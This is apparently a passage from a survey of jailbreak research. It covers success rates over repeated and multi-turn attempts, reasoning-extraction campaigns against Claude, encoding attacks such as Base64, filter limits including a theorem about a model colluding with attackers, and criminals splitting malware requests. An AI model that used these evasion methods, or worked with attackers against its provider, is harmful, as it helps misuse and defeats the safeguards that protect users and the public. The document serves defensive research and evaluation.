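1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *K* gives the chance that all *K* attempts fail. The results below are for an attack that works once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.001).

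| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Suppose the provider notices such attacks and closes each account after about 20 attempts. Each account then has only a 2% chance of success. But an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. Closing accounts helps to the extent that new ones are expensive or slow to obtain.

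In practice, attempts are not independent, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that, of ten forbidden questions, a model answers one with a probability of 1% per attempt and never answers the other nine. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen question now have only about a 10% chance of producing an answer. Attackers do better than the formula predicts if they learn from failure, and worse if the provider learns to recognise the attack. A technique that has worked once will also often work again, so the second success usually takes much less effort than the first.

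The formula also applies to scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, a test with 1,000 failed attempts has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, a judge model marked at least one answer as a success for half of the requests, while a cruder test that only looked for phrases of refusal did so for all 50. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

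### A sweep of 12,000 requests for Claude's reasoning

The best-documented sweep of jailbreak prompts against a live service tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than forbidden advice. Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers hide much of it from users. Competitors want this text because they can train their own models on it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a laboratory had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

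Anthropic does not say how many of the 12,000 techniques worked, but a low success rate can make a defence look better than it is. If 12 had worked, the success rate would be only 0.1%, yet the laboratory could discard the rest and use those 12. Its success rate would then depend on how well they worked and how long they kept working.

Such a test is also small enough to miss. The largest copying campaign in the same report peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and 12,000 requests are 0.4% of that. A filter for near-identical prompts would probably have caught few of them, because each request used a different technique. They shared a purpose, which is harder for a program to recognise than repeated wording.

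Anthropic's countermeasures make extraction less useful as well as less likely to succeed. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which does not help as much as the full reasoning in training another model. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning and, since Claude Fable 5.1, has prevented new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation on which that reasoning depends. It has also built classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Its investigators try to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation and act against them all together, rather than banning them one by one. Owners of accounts that show signs of resale may have to verify their identity. Anthropic has not published success rates from before and after these changes, so outsiders do not know their effect.

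### Success rates for single messages and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 separate prompts, then ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Several of the models have had successors since their report was published in May 2026. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models tested.

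| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Most of these models were much easier to jailbreak in a conversation than with a single message. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages but was jailbroken more than twice as often over several turns. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved the rate of successful jailbreaks in conversations, so an operator's choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of model.

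The Amazon results are a reason for caution. Nova Micro's rate fell by 34 percentage points with the extra turns, which should hardly make attacks less successful if the requests are the same, because an attacker can still stop after one message. But one half of the test counts prompts while the other counts attacks within conversations, and the two halves sort their material into different categories. The differences between the columns therefore reflect the choice of material as well as the number of turns.

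Other evidence supports treating conversations as a separate problem. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) ran controlled comparisons in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, and found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker spread a harmful aim across the turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries. A filter that checks one message at a time may therefore flag none of them. To detect the aim, it needs the whole conversation, or several if the attacker has divided the task among them.

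Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used a much stricter standard for success. Testing for the research organisation FAR.AI, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that work on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five areas. The areas were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500. In June and July 2026, a program tried each jailbreak on a few questions through the models' APIs and continued only with those that did well.

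On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's were universal in at least one area, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers estimated that an attacker using random search would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The test found no successes, but it can't rule out that 0.3% of all possible combinations work, because a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000. The test also left out programs that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to work better against well-defended models but cost more to run. Its automatic scoring was cautious about counting successes. Compared with human judgements, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and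 missed 23.6% of real successes.

Cisco found successful attacks on every model, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and GPT models. These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things. In the Cisco test, Conley and Chang counted each successful attack separately and included milder material such as profanity. In the FAR.AI test, Timm and colleagues counted only methods that worked on most questions about the most dangerous subjects, where developers have concentrated their safeguards.

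### What a success rate says about risk

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on these numbers. Conley and Chang want companies to use them when deciding whether to release or buy a model, because real attackers adapt and retry. They acknowledge that they deliberately chose difficult prompts, so their rates do not show how often attacks succeed in the real world. They tested the models without the filters and instructions that an operator might add.

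Nguyen and colleagues question whether jailbreak success rates from different studies measure the same thing. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when scored by a judge model. In one set of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also turned one attack's lead of 32 percentage points over another into a deficit of 50.

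Timm and colleagues draw attention to the weakest model on the market, since an attacker who fails with one model can move to another. Anthropic observed this when staff at the Chinese company Zhipu, who wanted to copy Claude Fable's abilities in computer security, gave up on that model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that they thought had weaker safeguards. Strong defences at one company may therefore move some abuse elsewhere instead of preventing it.

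A success rate is best read as a measure of the effort an attacker needs, and it does not show how much harm the answer makes possible. Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because every model faces the same questions and the same judge. For serious misuse, the rate of universal jailbreaks is probably more informative than the rate of single successes, since someone planning a complex attack needs answers to many questions.

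### Rate limits and duplicate matching

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send per minute. This slows a scripted attack but does not make any attempt less likely to succeed. At 60 requests a minute, 1,000 attempts take about 17 minutes and 250,000 take almost three days. With 50 accounts, the 250,000 attempts take less than an hour and a half. The limit therefore hinders someone with one account much more than someone who can buy accounts in bulk.

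*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examined attackers who divide a harmful task among accounts that the provider cannot connect. On 91 tasks, when attackers could retry and see the results, even an ideal defender could not limit their success without also refusing many harmless requests. The study concludes that a provider needs either independent evidence that links the accounts or a way to make new identities and retries costly. Identity checks and payment rules may therefore limit repeated attempts more than a better filter would.

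Duplicate matching compares each new prompt with a store of known attacks. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a filter that uses such a store to recognise known attack patterns quickly. Duplicate matching works well against people who paste prompts from a forum. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions for their test.

Rewording is the obvious weakness, as the experiment on ChatGPT had shown in 2023. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of filter can store an attack only after encountering it, and then recognises variants poorly. Looser matching would catch more variants but also block more innocent users. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games.

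### Detection over a series of requests

An automated search sends many variations on one theme, a pattern that can't be seen in any single request. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that looks for such patterns across different users' accounts as requests arrive. AdvGuard, the detector for system-prompt extraction, compares queries only within a session. The paper reports that ordinary monitors do poorly on attacks that hide the evidence of misuse among many accounts, which the new monitor is designed to catch.

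Sabolić and colleagues tested this design against automated jailbreaks. Like AdvGuard, their monitor compares embeddings, and it groups each request with similar earlier ones. Once a group has five members, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether the requests together look like an attack. If so, the monitor blocks every later request that falls into the group, even if the request would look harmless on its own. The attacker then receives only refusals and can no longer tell which changes help.

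The researchers tried both search methods on 35 forbidden requests, first with a filter that checked each query separately and then with the monitor added.

| | Filter on single queries | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The number of harmless requests blocked, shown in the last row, is a serious drawback. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the filter alone would block about 3,500 harmless ones and the combined system about 35,000. Many people ask similar innocent questions, and one wrong decision about a group affects everyone with a request in it. The researchers think that better instructions for the second model could reduce these errors, but have not tested this.

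When the researchers redesigned the attacks to evade the monitor, success rates rose again to between 89% and 100%. The monitor therefore protects well against existing programs but not against a capable attacker who adapts to it. The defence used general-purpose models, and a provider that trained its own might do better.

A provider can group requests this way without knowing who owns each account. The method works for repeated attempts because they resemble one another. The parts of a divided task may have little in common, which is why the study of unlinkable accounts reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

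### Rapid Response

Some researchers accept that new jailbreaks will get through and try to limit how long they work. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a filter on very few examples. After the provider discovers a successful jailbreak, a language model writes up to 1,000 variants of it for other harmful requests. The provider then trains its input filter on these variants and on harmless requests.

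The tests covered six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. After seeing one example of each kind, the retrained filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of modified kinds it had not seen by 93.6%. Training with the generated variants brought the average success rate down to about 1.3%, compared with 12% without them. Filters made of text-matching rules did nearly as well on the original kinds of attack but noticeably worse on the modified ones.

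The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This may be partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The experiment assumed that the provider had already found a working example of each jailbreak and could recognise harmful answers afterwards. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges. It offers little protection where one answer can do great damage, because a jailbreak has to succeed before the filter can be trained to block it.

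Ming and colleagues describe a similar system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used commercially since April 2026 to update its filter. Staff confirm a new type of jailbreak or harmful content and supply at least 30 examples. Software agents then generate about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the filter, focusing on the kinds of mistake it makes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

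This is a large improvement, but at 60 requests a minute, one account could still send between 57,600 and 86,400 requests while the filter is being retrained, and retraining starts only after somebody notices the attack. Rapid retraining limits how long a method stays useful, but the provider also has to find and close the accounts to limit how much an attacker gains in the meantime.

### Bug bounties

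A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so defenders can see the first example of an attack before a criminal uses it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme for Anthropic's trained filters that received 113 jailbreak reports through the platform HackerOne. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and the researchers used 85 in their analysis. Some participants probably used scripts too. When the researchers estimated how many hours people had spent on the attacks, they checked how the estimate changed if they left out queries that arrived too fast to have been sent by hand.

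Sabolić and colleagues reported that no participant found a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the filters were hard to defeat with the participants' methods and time, but automated methods have improved since. A bounty also reveals only what people choose to report. Researchers may report a working technique for the reward and credit, but a laboratory that wants to copy a model's reasoning gains more by keeping it secret.

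## Encoded requests and encoded answers, since 2023

An attacker can encode a request or ask the model to encode its answer. An encoded request may get past an input filter that would have blocked the same question in plain English. An encoded answer may get past the output filter, even if the question was not disguised. The sender can put a request in any form, but a model normally disguises an answer only because the user told it to, so the conversation often contains a clue about how to decode the answer.

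Base64, the usual example, is a standard way to write data using only 64 ordinary characters. Email programs use it to send attachments. It has no key, so anyone can reverse it. A filter that only looks for the word "weather" would miss the word when it is written in Base64.

| Text | Meaning | Does the filter find "weather"? |
|---|---|---|
| weather | weather | Yes |
| d2VhdGhlcg== | weather | No |
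| dGhlIHdlYXRoZXI= | the weather | No |

Adding "d2VhdGhlcg==" to the blocked words would not catch the last line, because Base64 converts characters in groups of three and the extra word moves the letters of "weather" into different groups. The filter therefore has to decode the text before searching it. An output filter has the same problem when a model writes its forecast in Base64.

Base64 is one of many disguises. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups it with misspellings, split words, rewording, look-alike letters from other alphabets and rarely used languages. Ciphers replace letters according to a rule. Invisible characters are stored in the text but not shown on the screen, so a word containing them can look normal to a person but not match the filter's list. Rarely used languages can get past filters that had little training in them, though people who speak those languages may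 not be trying to disguise anything.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains the weakness by comparing two stages of training. A model first learns from a very large and varied collection of text, which teaches it many languages and some codes. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore learn to follow encoded instructions without learning to refuse the harmful ones. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation, because the model's abilities extend to more forms of text than its refusals do.

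"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested 32 harmful requests. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. Encoding only one of the two had a much smaller effect. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, complied with only 3%. Its replies were unclear in 91% of cases, usually because it could not understand the request, so the weakness appeared only once models could read Base64.

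Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, because each new ability would need its own safety training. They expected, for example, that a successor to GPT-4 might learn to follow instructions in a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not read reliably. Their evidence for the cause was indirect because they could not inspect the companies' training data.

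### Later models and misleading scores

Developers can reduce the mismatch by adding encoded requests to safety training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Base64 had a limited effect on two later Qwen2.5 models, although about a fifth of their answers still exceeded the harmfulness threshold.

A low success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the request. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, put 300 harmful requests in seven forms to five small open models. The table gives the results for four of these forms.

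| Form of the request | Complied | Responded safely | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Base64 looks like the safest form in the first column because the models often misunderstood the encoded requests, as the last column shows. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, answered one encoded request for help with a cyberattack with a recipe for tomato sauce. Of the 343 requests that the models had answered in plain text, they misunderstood 299 in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. A model that was better at reading Base64 might have complied with the requests that these models misunderstood.

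The averages depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful answers. Maddula also found that the automatic judge recorded misunderstandings more often than a human did, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 65.6%. The models had at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell through APIs.

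Maddula's test had no harmless requests for comparison. Without them, a model that refuses everything in Base64 also looks safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and calculates

Δ = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

If a model refuses 90% of harmful encoded requests and 88% of harmless ones, Δ, the difference between the two rates, is only 2 percentage points. The model is reacting to the encoding and hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, Δ is 85 points. The paper also tests the surrounding instructions without the encoding, since an unusual instruction can cause refusals by itself.

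An attacker whose disguise succeeds may still get a poor answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of a model's answers by up to 91%, and that greater capability did not reduce the loss. Anthropic measured a similar loss in its 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult four-choice science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%. But the losses varied widely between attacks, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models now keep their abilities when jailbroken, so providers can no longer count on a disguised answer being a poor one.

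### The gap between a filter and the model behind it

Because a filter has to check every message, providers usually choose a small model, which is fast and cheap but can read fewer forms of text than the large model it protects. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two widely used open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in each of eight encodings. WildGuard blocked none, and Llama Guard 3 blocked two, both in the same cipher.

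Llama Guard 3 probably failed because it can't decode Base64. Meta built it from Llama 3.1 8B, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that the chat version of this small model couldn't decode Base64. If the model behind the filter can't decode it either, the filter's failure does little damage, because the user gets something like the tomato sauce recipe. The failure is dangerous when a provider puts a small filter in front of a model that reads the encoding easily. The gap in decoding ability can grow each time the provider replaces the main model with a better one and keeps the old filter.

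Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is expensive if it requires a second large model to check every message. A provider can instead add a decoder to a small filter, or let the filter use information from inside the main model.

### Two proofs and their assumptions

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, also proved limits on filters that judge answers by their meaning. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user requests, and that the user may be able to decode text whose encoding the filter does not know. They required a filter that forbids a text to forbid every encoded version that the recipient can decode.

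Under these assumptions, the filter must allow every possible answer or none. Suppose a model can answer only "rain", "sun", "wind" or "snow", and the provider forbids "rain". If the user tells the model to swap "rain" and "sun", the answer "sun" means rain. Under a different swap, "wind" or "snow" could mean rain. If the filter cannot determine which swap the user chose, any of the four words could mean rain, so it has to block them all.

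The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Models make mistakes when applying complicated disguises, although running code helps. An attacker also has to choose a disguise before knowing the answer. The theorem requires the filter to block anything that could have a forbidden meaning, however unlikely, whereas a real filter can consider that "sun" nearly always means sun. An API user usually has to explain the disguise to the model, so a filter that has the whole conversation may work it out.

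Glukhov and colleagues do not prove the same result for requests. They argue that a request may contain a program, and that no general method can determine what every program will do. This limit strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but predicting a real program's behaviour without running it is also hard.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that are much faster than the model. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a known amount of computing to solve. The solver has to calculate

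*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder at each step. If *r* = 2, *t* = 5 and *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4.

The puzzle's setter knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. They divide the exponent, 2^5 = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keep the remainder, 12. Dividing 2^12 = 4,096 by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves little here, but if *t* is a billion and *n* has hundreds of digits, the setter needs only a few thousand steps, while the solver needs a billion that must be done in sequence and so cannot be shared among computers.

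The proof uses a prompt that looks innocent but contains a harmful instruction hidden in a time-lock puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from harmless ones.

However, the theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for the puzzle, solves it and follows the hidden instruction. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later led to damaging attacks.

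The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Three further theorems cover stronger filters, but all three assume a model that works against its provider. In two, the model cooperates with the attacker through secret or public keys. In the third, a malicious model produces harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. These theorems do not prove that a filter as capable as an ordinary model must fail.

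Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would be useful, because a provider could use it in place of the original model and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. Their objection is weaker where a provider broadly trusts its model and wants a second check on unusual requests. Common encodings also differ from time-lock puzzles, since a program can decode Base64 almost instantly. Small filters miss Base64 because they have not been trained to read it and have no decoder, and a provider can fix both problems.

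### Normalising and decoding text before judging it

Normalising converts variants of a text to a standard form, for example by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with the usual ones. Decoding reverses an encoding such as Base64. Both happen before the filter checks the text.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that searches for stretches of Base64, decodes them and then classifies the result. Encoded requests otherwise look similar to harmless text in the numerical form that the classifier uses. Base64 is not always easy to recognise, because ordinary text can consist of the same characters. The word "rainfall", for instance, is valid Base64 but decodes to gibberish. A decoder also handles only the encodings its designers included.

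*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting encoded text without decoding it, by measuring the average number of characters per token. Models divide familiar words into a few long tokens and unfamiliar strings into many short ones. For example, an ordinary 40-character sentence might take 10 tokens, an average of 4 characters each, while an encoded string of the same length might take 25, an average of 1.6. This check takes very little computation and works without identifying the encoding. But it doesn't show whether the hidden text is harmful, and it might also flag text in languages that the model divides into short tokens.

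Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested decoding on a larger scale. They used two small models that accept text and images, and disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including Base64 and text inside pictures. Before the filter judged a request, the main model copied out any text in the picture and restated the request in plain language. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the eleven disguises worked.

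| Defence | Success rate on Qwen2.5-VL | Success rate on InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89% | 94% |
| Best filter alone | 66% | 82% |
| Best filter with decoding | 68% | 70% |

Decoding helped on one model but not on the other. It stopped most of the individual disguises, but an attacker needs only one that works. On average, a single disguise succeeded about a quarter as often as the whole set did, so reporting only the average would make the defence look much better than it was.

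Some of the failures came from the decoding. For text in pictures, a direct copy preserved about 80% of the important words in the original request, but a plain-language version preserved only 40%, and the filters did better with the direct copy. Having the filters check the text both before and after decoding reduced the attacks' success rate to between 43% and 69%, but most of the filters then blocked 83% to 91% of harmless requests.

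These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary customers would experience, because the researchers chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Even with no filter, the two models refused 26% and 60% of them. Still, every setting that kept the attack success rate at or below 40% refused at least 70% of the harmless requests. The filters differed widely. When text-only filters were given text copied from pictures, Llama Guard 3 blocked 9 percentage points more harmless requests and WildGuard 69 points more.

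### Judging the request and the answer together

Some disguised answers make sense only alongside the request. Suppose a filter blocks weather forecasts, and a user asks the model to write "carrots" instead of "rain". The answer "expect carrots by noon" looks odd but harmless on its own. A filter that also has the request can recognise it as a forecast. By contrast, a capable output filter can decode a Base64 answer without the request.

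In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude whose filters judged requests and answers separately. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, ciphers and encodings that got past the output filter were among the most successful strategies. The company later tested a filter that judges each part of the answer together with the request. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 with separate filters. That is about half the rate, although two discoveries are too few for a precise comparison.

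The attackers' disguises also made the challenge harder to score. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the automatic grader had included extra steps to decode disguised answers and used a model that did not refuse the task. Researchers who leave out such steps may count a successful attack as a failure.

### Reading the model's internal state

A provider can also screen requests using the lists of numbers that the main model produces as it processes text. These numbers represent the text's meaning and can be similar for the same sentence in different languages. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) scored each stage of processing by taking the average similarity between sentences and their translations and subtracting the average similarity between unrelated sentences. They then trained a small classifier on the numbers from the highest-scoring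 stage.

The classifier was about 86% accurate across 53 natural languages and 73% across 20 encodings and ciphers. It tended to work better in languages the main model understood well, which are also the ones where the model could give a useful harmful answer. It took 0.04 seconds in a test where the fastest separate filter took 4.85, because the main model had already done most of the computation.

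This method only partly closes the gap between filter and model. Verma and colleagues found that a version for images detected only 0.4% of harmful requests written in Base64 inside a picture. Like some defences against prompt extraction, the method also needs access to the model's internals, which operators on a commercial API lack.

### Withholding unreadable answers

A provider can refuse to send any answer that its filter cannot read. This stops answers in an unknown cipher without decoding them, but it does not stop an encoded answer that reads as ordinary English, such as a forecast about carrots. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the system may send only texts from an approved list. A furniture shop could perhaps manage with 200 approved replies about deliveries and returns, but a coding assistant could not work from a fixed list.

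The rule would also affect many people with good reasons to use encodings. Developers put small images into web pages as Base64 and find encoded strings in error messages. Translators may work in languages that the filter had little training on. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs harmful examples with harmless ones, such as decoding the words "Hello World", asking why web addresses contain "%20" instead of a space, or practising Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. Harmful and harmless requests have the same form, so a filter has to distinguish them by their content.

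Suppose a coding service receives a million requests a day, of which 2% contain encoded text, and one in a thousand of those is abusive. A ban on encodings would block 20 abusive requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. Anthropic's latest combined system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, or 500 requests in a million, but it covers a narrow range of subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Operators can often be stricter than providers without blocking much legitimate use, since a furniture shop's assistant, for example, doesn't need to write Base64.

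### How often attackers use encoding

Encoding is far more prominent in research than in the available records of crime. In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported finding no sophisticated encoding in prompt logs that criminals had accidentally exposed. The attackers mostly claimed to have permission for what they were doing. Some also told the model that they were taking part in a hacking competition, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports. One group disguised its purpose in plain English by choosing neutral verbs.

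These logs are better evidence on this question than a provider's list of blocked requests, because an encoded request that gets past a filter may never appear on that list but remains in the attacker's log. However, the logs come from careless attackers, and Talos does not say how many it examined. Its wording also does not rule out simple encodings.

Researchers study encodings more often than criminals use them, partly because a short program can convert hundreds of test questions into Base64 in seconds and the results are easy to compare. Criminals have little reason to encode a request if a false claim of permission is enough to get a working answer. In Anthropic's public challenge, where filters blocked the simpler approaches, encodings became one of the most successful strategies. Encodings may therefore be rare in the Talos logs because the other safeguards were weak, and they could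 become more common as providers improve those safeguards. For now, better checks on claims of permission would probably prevent more of the abuse that Talos found than making filters able to decode another cipher. Decoding matters most for subjects such as chemical weapons, where the filters are already strong and a single detailed answer could do serious harm.

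## Requests for malware, since 2023

Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes several underground forum posts in which criminals discussed malware written with ChatGPT, within a month of its release at the end of November 2022. On 21 December a member known as USDoD posted an encryption script, said it was the first he had written and confirmed that OpenAI's model had helped him finish it. Check Point thought someone who corrected the script's errors could turn it into ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. On 29 December another member posted a working program that searched a computer for files of 12 common types, copied and compressed them, and uploaded the copies to a server.

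The second program was crude and sent the stolen files to the thief unencrypted. In *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that such code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told SC Media that only the speed surprised him, because he hadn't expected malicious tools within two to three weeks. The posts show what forum members could make, but not that anyone used these programs against a victim.

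Malware can be hard to recognise from its code. Like the file stealer, a backup program searches for documents, compresses them and uploads them. The stealer is malware because it runs on somebody else's computer without the owner's consent, which a provider normally can't check. ChatGPT already had restrictions on malware, but according to CS Hub's *Cybercriminals are using ChatGPT to create malware*, one forum user claimed to get round them by describing what the program should do.

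### State-backed groups and building blocks, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft published their first joint disclosure. OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups linked to governments, two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes mostly ordinary office and programming work, such as translating technical papers, looking up public information and debugging code. In the uses closest to malware, the Iranian group researched how malware avoids detection, and one of the Chinese groups researched how to hide a running program.

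OpenAI concluded that its models offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could do with public non-AI tools. Experts who tested GPT-4 for the company had reached the same view. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers' use of AI models* (2024) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI also published principles for dealing with state-backed hackers, which included blocking their accounts.

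By June 2025 OpenAI was describing people who used ChatGPT to develop malware step by step. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement, and then abandoned it. The requests included fixing a faulty web connection and changing the settings of Windows' antivirus program. The developer hid the finished malware, which could steal passwords and browser sessions, in a fake copy of a tool that displays crosshairs in video games.

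OpenAI detected the activity even though the developer changed accounts, and the site that hosted the fake tool took it down. OpenAI called the malware's abilities "not particularly novel" and saw no sign that it had spread widely. It also pointed out that the developer's use of ChatGPT had given it the chance to find the malware early.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a case in which refusals clearly changed what users asked for. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups, partly because the users posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. The model refused direct requests for malicious programs, including programs that record keystrokes. The users then asked for building blocks, such as code to convert a program into another format or to read data saved by a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI noted that some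 of these outputs were "not inherently malicious". The users were not beginners, since many of their requests required detailed knowledge of Windows.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a second case study with the same main title, describes a group of accounts that wrote in Korean. Each account worked mainly on one task, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network. Many of the requests were dual-use. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in a related campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. In both October cases, it reported no evidence that its models had provided capabilities beyond what was already public.

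### Why splitting a task works

A request for a single building block of malware is weak evidence against the user, because many more honest programmers than malware authors need the same code. Suppose a coding service has 10,000 honest users for every malware author, and malware authors are ten times as likely as honest users to ask for each of four building blocks. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the user is a malware author by ten, so a user who asks for all four is as likely to be a malware author as an honest user.

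| Building blocks requested by one user | Honest users for each malware author |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| One | 1,000 |
| Two | 100 |
| Three | 10 |
| Four | 1 |

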